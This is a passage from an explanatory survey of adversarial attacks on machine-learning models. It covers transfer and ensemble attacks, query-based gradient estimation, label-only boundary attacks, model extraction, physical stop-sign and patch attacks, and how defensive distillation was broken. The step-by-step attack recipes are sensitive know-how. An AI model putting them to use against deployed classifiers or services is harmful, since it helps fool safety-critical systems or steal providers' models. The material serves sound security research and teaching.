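To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels each network gives to images around one photo, on a plane spanned by the VGG-16 gradient and a random direction. The region each network labels correctly had a similar outline in all five. An untargeted example only has to leave this region, so a step that leaves it on one network usually leaves it on another. A targeted example has to land in the region of one specific wrong label, and those regions differed between networks, especially far from the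 photo. Each plane also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attack that moves along a single gradient direction will usually not reach its target label.

Liu and colleagues present the plots, which come from a single photo, as a partial explanation of transfer. Papernot's group had earlier found that a substitute's gradients correlate with the target's, which would help explain transfer, but the gradients of these ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other. Similar decision boundaries seem to matter more for transfer than similar gradients.

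Their remedy was to attack several networks at once. If $J_i(x')_t$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target label $t$ for the altered image $x'$, the attacker minimizes

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i J_i(x')_t\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, $d$ measures the change to the image and $\lambda$ sets how much that change counts. An image that satisfies several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Liu's group made examples on four networks and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label to 38% to 46% of them when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNets probably did worse partly because two close relatives were always in the ensemble.

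The group also tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels irrelevant to the photo, but only 2% received one close to the attacker's target. For examples made on the ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai labeled one photo of a rose hip, altered to pass for a Buddhist stupa, as "Buddha" and "temple". The researchers judged by eye which labels were close, so the 18% is approximate.

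Later work shows that transfer depends heavily on the choice of source model. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images and tested transfer between all of them, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Averaged over source models, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for another. Transfer was higher when source and target shared an architecture, pretraining data or final training data. But the rate rose to 64.48% when they counted an attack on an image as successful if any example from any permitted source fooled the target, even though no source had the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. That rate is an upper bound, since an attacker might have to try up to 80 versions of an image on the target to find one that works. A low average transfer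 rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker with many sources and a few dozen queries.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees confidence scores does not need a substitute model. The toy spam filter assigns a score of 0.95 to a message containing "free" twice. Adding one "meeting" lowers the score to 0.82, so two queries show the direction and approximate size of that feature's effect. Repeating this for every feature gives an estimate of the whole gradient.

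Inception-v3, a common ImageNet classifier, takes images with 268,203 pixel values, so estimating a single gradient with two queries per value would take over half a million queries. The attack in *ZOO* changes only a few values at a time, searches over a smaller version of the perturbation and concentrates on the pixels that seem to matter most. These steps made it feasible to attack Inception-v3 without a substitute model.

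*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a cheaper estimate. The attacker draws $n$ random directions $u_i$, each covering all the pixels at once, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i$$

where $f$ is the score of interest and $\sigma$ is a small step. Directions that raise the score count positively and those that lower it count negatively, so the sum points roughly along the gradient. The attacker takes a step, returns to the perturbation budget if the step went over it, and estimates again. The estimate is noisy, but many rough steps can cost less than a few exact ones.

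Earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers needed millions of queries per image. The new method produced the first targeted example against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned at most ten labels with scores of unclear meaning. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimated that the attack probably took about 20,000 queries for one image.

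Later attacks did not use gradients. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) picks a random direction from a fixed set, tries adding it to the image and subtracting it, and keeps whichever change helps. It takes fewer than 20 lines of code. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes random square patches of the image by about as much as the perturbation budget allows. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. It sometimes beat even white-box attacks, because misleading gradients don't affect it. By 2026, the strongest score-based attacks could make an adversarial example in dozens of queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence against them.

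### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

A service can remove the scores and return only the label. Small changes to an input far from the decision boundary then don't change the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Lowd and Meek had solved this problem for linear classifiers, but a neural network's boundary is curved.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reversed the usual order. Most attacks start at the original photo and look for an error, while their Boundary Attack starts with an error and works back toward the photo:

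1. Start from an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random pixel noise. For a targeted attack, use any photo of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance to the original photo, and query the model. If the new image is no longer adversarial, discard the step.
3. Otherwise move slightly toward the original photo and query again. Keep the move if the image is still adversarial.
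4. Repeat until no further progress toward the photo is possible.

The attack also adjusts its step size. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half the sideways steps should stay on the adversarial side, so if far fewer do, the steps are too long.

The resulting changes were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks on ImageNet networks, but they took many queries to find. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image, while the white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes through the network. A less perfect result takes far fewer queries. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, people would clearly see a cat in an image that the model still classified as a Dalmatian.

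Brendel's group also attacked two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top label. A few logos needed as little change as ImageNet photos to fool the model, but most images needed far more, and some of the results were slightly noisy. The group presents five images for each model and gives no overall success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how often it does.

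Much of the later work tries to use fewer queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) points out that the Boundary Attack discards every step that crosses back over the boundary, and instead uses batches of labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. GeoDA, one of seven label-only attacks compared in *Back in Black* (2021), treats the boundary near the photo as flat, which saves further queries where the curvature is low. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) extends the approach from images to structured data. It widens the search until the label flips, then halves the gap between the last normal point and the first adversarial one.

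A larger reduction in queries came from using a substitute model again, but only to narrow the search. Liu, Shi and colleagues found in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) that adversarial perturbations mostly lie in a small set of directions, many of which different models share. The attacker computes gradients on a public model, trains a second network to compress them, and draws random directions only from the compressed space. Against a bird classifier, HopSkipJumpAttack needed about 10,000 queries per image to reduce accuracy from 100% to 66% within a fixed budget. The modified version needed fewer than 1,000.

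That tenfold reduction is close to a best case. The bird classifier had been pretrained on ImageNet, the same collection that supplied the attacker's images, and the gains were smaller on general ImageNet classifiers and on a car classifier. The method also works without this overlap. An attacker using photos of celebrities' faces against a bird classifier trained from scratch still cut the typical overall length of the change needed from 1.81 to about 0.75.

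### Copying the model itself

The interface that lets an attacker fool a model can also let them steal it. Model extraction recovers a model's parameters, or a close copy of its behavior, from its answers. It developed in parallel with adversarial examples but with a different goal, which was to avoid the fees that services charge for queries by using a copy instead.

Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, treated each returned score as an equation. For a logistic regression with $d$ features, weights $w$ and constant term $\beta$, the score $p$ satisfies

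$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so each query gives one linear equation, and $d+1$ suitable queries determine all $d+1$ unknowns. The toy spam filter has three unknowns, so three queries are enough. An empty message scores 0.269, which gives $\beta = -1$. A message with "free" once scores 0.731, so the weight of "free" is 2. A message with "meeting" once scores 0.076, so the weight of "meeting" is −1.5. The attacker now knows the whole filter and can compute its gradient directly.

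For neural networks the equations are no longer linear, but an optimizer can often solve them approximately. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, have no such equations, so the attacker uses the scores to tell the tree's branches apart. Tramèr's team demonstrated extraction on Amazon's and BigML's services. Extraction still worked when the scores were hidden, but it took up to 100 times more queries, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

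*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on model extraction and defences against it. Most of the attacks train a substitute, as Papernot's does, and some produce a nearly identical copy from labels alone. The survey distinguishes a copy's accuracy on the task from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the target, including on the target's mistakes. Accuracy is what matters to a competitor who wants a free product, while an attacker who wants to craft adversarial examples needs the copy to match the target's decision boundaries. The survey also reports that attackers can get around many defences and that others work only under specific conditions. Published extraction of large commercial language models has been partial, as in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

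### Answers, queries and surrogate data

In the Berkeley threat models, an attacker could query a classifier, but the number of queries and the detail of each answer received little attention. Lowd and Meek had required only that the number of queries grow polynomially. Once attackers could succeed against hosted models, both factors determined whether an attack was practical.

| Attack | Answers used | Queries | Result |
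|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model, 2016 | Labels | 800 in total | Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of altered digits |
| Estimated gradient, 2018 | Scores for up to ten labels | About 20,000 for one image | One targeted example against Google Cloud Vision |
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | Labels | 1.2 million per image | Near-minimal changes on ResNet-50 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, tested in 2026 | Labels | About 10,000 per image | Bird classifier's accuracy reduced to 66% |
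| The same attack with a public model, 2026 | Labels and outside images | Under 1,000 per image | Bird classifier's accuracy reduced to 66% |
| Strongest score-based attacks, 2026 | Scores | Dozens per image | One adversarial example |

Only the two HopSkipJumpAttack rows are directly comparable, because the other attacks had different target models, goals and budgets. The attacker also makes the substitute's 800 queries only once, and can then create any number of examples without further queries.

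These attacks differ first in how much each answer reveals. The term "black box" covers services that return every score, ten scores or only a single label, so Brendel and colleagues classified attacks by the information they use. Label-only attacks still usually need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. Hiding the scores therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but doesn't rule it out, and the same turned out to be true of membership inference.

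A second variable is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker may make. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes both this limit and the perturbation budget in its definition of a score-based attack, so an attack that runs out of queries has failed. Providers can charge for queries or watch for unusual bursts of them, but Papernot and colleagues noted that an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

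The remaining variable is surrogate data, meaning the images, labels and public models that the attacker already has. Papernot's attacker has 100 digits, Liu and Chen's has five ImageNet networks, and the 2026 attacker has a public model and photos of the wrong subject. Surrogate data can replace queries, as the tenfold reduction in queries on the bird classifier shows, so a limit of 1,000 queries per image means little unless the threat model also states what surrogate data the attacker has.

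## Physical objects and the limits on what an attacker may change

The attackers in the earlier experiments write the model's input themselves, as a file of pixel values or a list of keyword counts. Someone who wants a passing car to misread a stop sign can change the sign, but the car's own camera and software produce the pixels. Threat models for neural networks mostly ignored this difference until 2016.

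### From the scene to the model

A car that reads road signs processes its input in four stages:

1. The scene contains the sign, its background and the light at that moment.
2. The camera turns the scene into pixels, with some noise. Distance and angle change from frame to frame.
3. Software finds the sign in the frame, cuts it out and resizes it.
4. The classifier labels the cropped image. The car may take a majority vote over several frames before it acts.

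A digital attacker changes the pixels just before stage 4, while a roadside attacker can only change the scene. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the difficulties this creates. The attacker controls the sign but not the background, which most digital attacks also alter. The camera may not register very small changes. Printers get some colors wrong and cannot produce others. The same altered sign has to fool the classifier from many distances and angles.

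An attacker with access to the car could also interfere at stage 2. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera lens, so the attacker never has to touch the sign.

### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether small perturbations still fool a classifier after an image is printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photos with white-box attacks on Inception-v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. Software then cropped each image from the photo and passed it to the classifier. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images.

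They compared the fast gradient sign method with iterative attacks, which, like Biggio's, take many small steps within the budget. One iterative attack pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered printouts | Photos of unaltered printouts |
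|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that was most effective on image files became the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. In separate digital tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80–90% of the iterative examples from fooling the classifier, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. Selecting images on which the untargeted iterative attack had already succeeded with high confidence did not help the attacker, as the classifier's accuracy on the photos rose from 49.0% to 60.0%.

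An attacker can plan for this loss of effectiveness. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the test with an iPhone, six images and perturbation budgets between 2/255 and 16/255, but its attack computes the loss function from the model's predictions on photographed printouts. The model's accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, but the same examples worked poorly as attacks when used as image files.

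Kurakin's group pointed the phone almost straight at the page, in normal indoor light. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that their printed examples seemed to work only when lighting, distance and angle varied little. These conditions vary much more from a moving car.

### Spectacle frames

At about the same time, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) presented a physical attack on face recognition. The researchers printed a colored pattern on eyeglass frames so that a face-recognition network would identify the wearer as someone else. Kurakin's attack could change every pixel a little, while this one could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount.

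The attacker collects several photos of the wearer and looks for one pattern that lowers the loss for the chosen identity across all of them, so the pattern does not depend on one exact pose. The attack also penalizes colors that the printer cannot reproduce. If $P$ is the set of printable colors and $R$ the set of colors in the pattern, the penalty is

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R} \; \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

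The penalty for a color is the product of its distances from each printable color, so a printable color has a penalty of zero. If a printer can produce only the gray levels 0, 0.5 and 1, a pattern color of 0.5 has no penalty, while 0.7 has a penalty of 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.042.

The glasses fooled the network in portraits taken from the front, with little variation in pose, distance or lighting. This is a reasonable test for a checkpoint where people stand still, but it is little evidence that the glasses would fool a street camera.

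### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt's group chose road signs because viewing conditions vary so much. Their attack solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, l\big)\Big]$$

The $x_i$ are images of the sign, including photos taken from different distances and angles, as well as versions with artificial changes in cropping and brightness. The mask $M$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. $T_i$ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in image $i$. The last term is the average loss for the target label $l$.

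To decide where to place the stickers, the group first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favors changing few pixels. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then drew a mask over those areas in the shape of graffiti or abstract art and recomputed the pattern. They expected people to ignore graffiti because it is common on real signs.

They attacked two classifiers they trained themselves, one on US signs and one mostly on German signs. For the standing tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the moving tests, they filmed it on a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label, a speed limit.

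| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Standing | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Abstract stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These success rates are high, but the attackers knew the model's weights and cropped every image by hand to match the ones used to design the stickers. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images at random, the abstract stickers' success rate fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave most of the remaining crops a wrong label.

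A car also needs an object detector to find the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues reported that existing detectors still recognized the altered signs. The sticker group later reported that an improved version of their attack fooled YOLO, a widely used detector. The earlier result therefore did not show that detectors are safe, but fooling a classifier does not by itself show that a car would miss the sign.

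### Averaging over viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed a general method for making one object fool a classifier from many angles. They call it Expectation Over Transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, lighting changes and camera noise, and solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(l \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

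Here $t(x')$ is the classifier's input after transformation $t$, $l$ is the target label, and $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original after the same transformation. The distance uses a color space in which equal distances look like roughly equal differences to people.

Suppose darkening one spot on a toy turtle's shell raises the score for "rifle" by 3 from the left but lowers it by 4 from above, while darkening another spot raises it by 1 from both angles. An attack on the left view alone would choose the first spot, but an attack on the average of both views would choose the second, because the first lowers the average score by 0.5. The attacker gives up changes that work very well from only one angle, so they need a larger change overall. Athalye and colleagues observed in practice that the wider the range of transformations, the larger the perturbation had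 to be.

For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture, which is the color pattern on its surface. At each step, the program renders the object in 40 poses and averages the gradients. This works because, for a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. The program also varies the colors at random to allow for errors in 3D printing.

In simulation, they gave 10 objects 20 random target labels each. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of poses. They then printed two objects and took 100 photos of each while walking around them:

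| Object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle. This experiment shows that a physical adversarial object can work from most angles, at least against a known classifier. It involved only two objects, though, and some of the changes were visible. The method also cannot handle every transformation. For example, no pattern could survive a transformation that replaced each pixel with a random value.

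### Adversarial patches

Tom Brown and colleagues used the same averaging method to make an adversarial patch, a small picture that causes a chosen misclassification when someone places it in a scene. Their attack averages over different scenes as well as positions, sizes and angles. Because the patch does not depend on one object, an attacker can print it without knowing where it will end up.

A patch's perturbation budget limits the area of the change instead of the amount per pixel. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, but it can have any colors within that area. The spectacle frames and road-sign stickers follow the same principle. Physical attackers generally need large changes in a small area because a camera can easily pick up such changes.

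### A budget of 8/255

Most digital research has used a limit on every pixel instead. A common choice is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$. Image files usually store the red, green and blue value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. With this budget, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction. The attacker can make such a change to every value in the image at once.

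Researchers need to limit how much an attacker may change an image, because otherwise the attacker could replace a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies and nobody has to check each image. Kurakin's group used budgets of at most 16/255 for their printed images because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them, and because these budgets still caused many errors. A fixed budget also lets researchers compare attacks and defences by a single number, the share of test images that an attacker can cause a model to misclassify within that budget.

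The number does not measure how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a photo by one pixel is hard to notice, but along a sharp border between black and white it changes some values by 255, about 32 times the budget. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the one-pixel shift as an example. It also shows a set of images that are all the same distance from an original, measured by the overall length of the change, although some look almost the same as the original and others look very different.

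### Attackers who do not need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues had a larger objection, that the budget describes an attacker who rarely exists. Their group included Goodfellow, who had helped to start this line of research. They sorted attackers by what they have to preserve and looked for a realistic case of each type:

| Constraint on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | No compelling case found |
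| The content has to survive | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | A banned person in disguise passing guards and face-recognition cameras |
| The input has to carry a payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone who pirates a match can crop the video noticeably because viewers will put up with it, and a spammer can write a message from scratch. In more than fifty papers on defences, by contrast, the attacker receives a random test image and can change it only slightly.

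Gilmer's group also questioned the stop sign example. An attacker can knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Each of these takes less skill than making an adversarial sticker, and knocking a sign over works in any lighting. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs down. In the checkpoint example, the group argued that an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which would fool the guards as well as the camera.

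An altered stop sign that people still recognize may go unrepaired for longer than one that has been knocked down. Gilmer's group accept that less noticeable attacks can give an attacker deniability and more time before detection, but treat these as advantages rather than strict requirements. Eykholt's stickers fit this view because they are easy to see, and the attackers only need people to take them for vandalism.

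The small budget is also useful for showing that a model is weak, though less useful for showing that it is secure. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a model that fails at 8/255 fails against stronger attackers too. But a model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still fail when someone rotates the image or adds a patch.

Outside security, researchers can also study small perturbations to learn how models work, as in the experiments on non-robust features. Gilmer's group accept this use and ask only that researchers state their purpose. This seems right, and it means the choice of budget depends on the claim being made. A study of how networks process images can use 8/255 without a realistic attacker, but researchers who claim to protect a car have to explain why an attacker would stay within that limit.

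### Driving and robot models in 2026

Many newer systems go beyond labelling images to answer questions about a scene, choose a manoeuvre or plan a series of movements. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) used 832 questions about driving, robot manipulation and other physical tasks to test 13 models that take images and text. Although the tasks were physical, the attacks were digital. Each attack was tried once, against a model whose parameters and scores the attacker could not see.

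| Input | Average error rate over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 32.9% |
| Patch attack limited to certain regions of the image | 33.0% |
| Image blended with a picture of the wrong answer | 44.8% |
| Strongest attack with a small per-pixel budget | 54.6% |

The patch attack, which Qi Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025 as physically realizable against driving models, added almost nothing to the ordinary error rate. But the patch had to transfer from other models, and one made with full knowledge of the target might do better. Most of the optimized attacks outperformed blending by fewer than ten points, so part of their effect may come from mixing the wrong answer into the picture.

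Larger models were not much safer. In one family, going from 9 billion to 122 billion parameters raised accuracy on unaltered images from 68.9% to 72.8% but made attacks only modestly less successful. Lou and colleagues also gave some models tools for inspecting an image. One set of tools made patches and some perturbations up to 8 percentage points more effective, because zooming in showed the model the altered area again.

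Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attacked a planner that uses LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. An encoder $E$ compresses the current camera image and an image of the goal each into a list of 192 numbers. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted result is as close as possible to the encoded goal. The main task is to push a T-shaped block into a given position.

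The attacker renders a fake goal with the block about 17 pixels away from where it should be, encodes it as $z^*$, and searches for an altered version $o'$ of the real goal image $o$:

$$\min_{o'} \; \|E(o') - z^*\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|o' - o\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The altered image looks like the real goal, but the planner treats it as the fake one. Over 300 simulated episodes, the planner's success rate fell from 87.0% to 32.3% with a budget of 4/255 and to 21.3% with 8/255. Random noise of up to 8/255 made no difference. With the larger budget, the block ended up closer to the fake goal than to the real one in 65% of episodes, so the attack steered the planner as well as disrupting it.

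The effect depended on the task. When a robot arm had to move a cube, the success rate fell only from 70.0% to 53.2% at 8/255, although the encoder was just as easy to fool. In 73% of those episodes, the cube started close enough to the goal.

This attack was digital and white-box, and Bhosikar and colleagues leave black-box versions to future work. It is also a concrete case of Gilmer's question. When the group gave the planner the fake goal image itself, without hiding the change, success fell to 18.3%, lower than with either perturbation. An attacker who can replace the goal image has no reason to make an invisible change unless someone checks the image first.

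The group also altered the camera images while the planner was working, which reduced success to 35.3% at 4/255. A physical version of this attack would be harder than one using a road sign. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a robot's actions change what it observes next. A printed pattern would therefore have to keep misleading the robot as its view changed, and each new image would give the robot another chance to correct the error.

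## Attackers who know the defence

Most of the attacks described so far targeted models with no special protection. Researchers also proposed defences, which are ways of training or running a model to stop such attacks, and at first tested them mostly with existing attacks. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Researchers made adaptive attacks a standard test only after a series of defences had been broken, and defensive distillation was one of the first to be broken.

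### Defensive distillation

An image classifier's raw class scores, called logits, become probabilities in its last step. The usual formula, softmax, can include a temperature $T$:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, the first class gets 99.995% at $T=1$, 73% at $T=10$ and 52.5% at $T=100$.

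Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned a method for compressing networks into a defence:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these soft labels might be 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
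4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Ordinary labels push a network towards full confidence even on ambiguous images. The group expected a network trained on soft labels to change its output little around each training image, which would give an attacker only small gradients to follow.

In the first tests, the group used their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a lot, to try to make the network misclassify 100 images as each of the nine other classes. At a temperature of 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 photos, and accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and McDaniel reported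 in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

### Why the gradient disappeared

The tiny gradients came from large logits rather than from smoothness. During training, the network's logits are divided by $T$ before they become probabilities, so the network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the sizes of the logits for each image and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature is set back to 1, the network gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. The other probabilities and the gradient are then usually so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero.

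The effect appears in models with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, where the correct class is A below 0.5 and B above it. An ordinary model has the logit $z = 10(x-0.5)$ for class B, and a second model, which mimics distillation, has $z = 1000(x-0.5)$. An attacker starts at $x=0.3$ and can change $x$ by up to 0.25.

| | Ordinary model | Model with logits 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Logit at 0.3 | −2 | −200 |
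| Probability of B at 0.3 | 0.12 | About $10^{-87}$ |
| Slope of the loss at 0.3 | 1.2 | About $10^{-84}$, which the computer stores as 0 |
| Label at 0.55 | B | B |

Both models change their label at the same point, so both are equally easy to fool. But the gradient sign attack moves the input to the right on the ordinary model and leaves it unchanged on the other.

Papernot and colleagues named this effect gradient masking in their paper on substitute models. The model loses its useful gradient but still has adversarial examples. In the sketch, the attacker can query the second model at a few points on either side of 0.5 and train an ordinary model, the substitute, on the labels. The substitute's probability rises gently from left to right, because nothing forces its logits to be huge. Its gradient at 0.3 therefore points right, and a step of 0.25 in that direction moves the input to 0.55,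 where the second model gives the wrong label.

The same thing happened with real networks. Papernot's group distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied to them directly but succeeded through a substitute at every temperature. Brendel and colleagues got a similar result with the label-only Boundary Attack. On MNIST, the attack needed only slightly larger changes for a distilled network than for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the changes were about twice as large by their measure, but still tiny.

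### Changing the objective

Carlini and Wagner first broke distillation with small changes to Papernot's own pixel attack. They divided the logits by $T$ before computing the probabilities, which brought the gradient back, and slightly changed the rule for choosing a pixel. The modified attack reached its target class in 96.4% of attempts against a distilled digit classifier, changing about 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an undistilled network. They had tuned the attack for the distilled network, which biases the comparison toward better results there, but the results give no sign that distillation added security.

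In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they built a more general attack. It searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a target label $t$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z$ denotes the logits, and $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. While another class has a higher logit than the target, $f$ is positive and the attacker tries to reduce it. With $\kappa = 0$, the search stops trying to raise the target's logit relative to the others once it matches the highest of them. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attacker search for an image that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

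The form of this objective comes from Szegedy's attack, but that attack used the ordinary loss, which depends on the probabilities. Logits don't flatten out as probabilities do. In the one-input sketch, the slope of the logit is 10 for one model and 1000 for the other, and both point right. The ordinary loss also makes it hard to choose the constant $c$, even on an undefended network. The loss was hundreds of thousands of times steeper at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image, so a constant large enough to start the search made it overshoot later. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives, and the ordinary loss gave the worst results.

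The new attack found an adversarial example for every image tested on the distilled networks. The table gives the average change needed to make a network assign a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Overall length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
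| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the largest pixel change needed to fool the network from about 3 to about 6 on the 0-to-255 scale. Carlini and Wagner call this marginal, which is fair for a defence that had seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 96% to under 1%. They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed. Raising the temperature had made the older attacks fail more often without making the network harder to fool.

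Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by transfer. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network nearly always fooled another ordinary network once the confidence parameter $\kappa$ reached about 20, and they fooled the distilled network every time at 40. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ made several older attacks work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

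They advised anyone proposing a defence to find out why an attack fails on it, because the reason may be superficial and a small modification may then make the attack work.

### Nine defences from one conference

The advice took time to spread. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed without proof that they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had set. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers said they had not intended it as a defence.

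The defences damaged the gradient in different ways, so each needed its own remedy.

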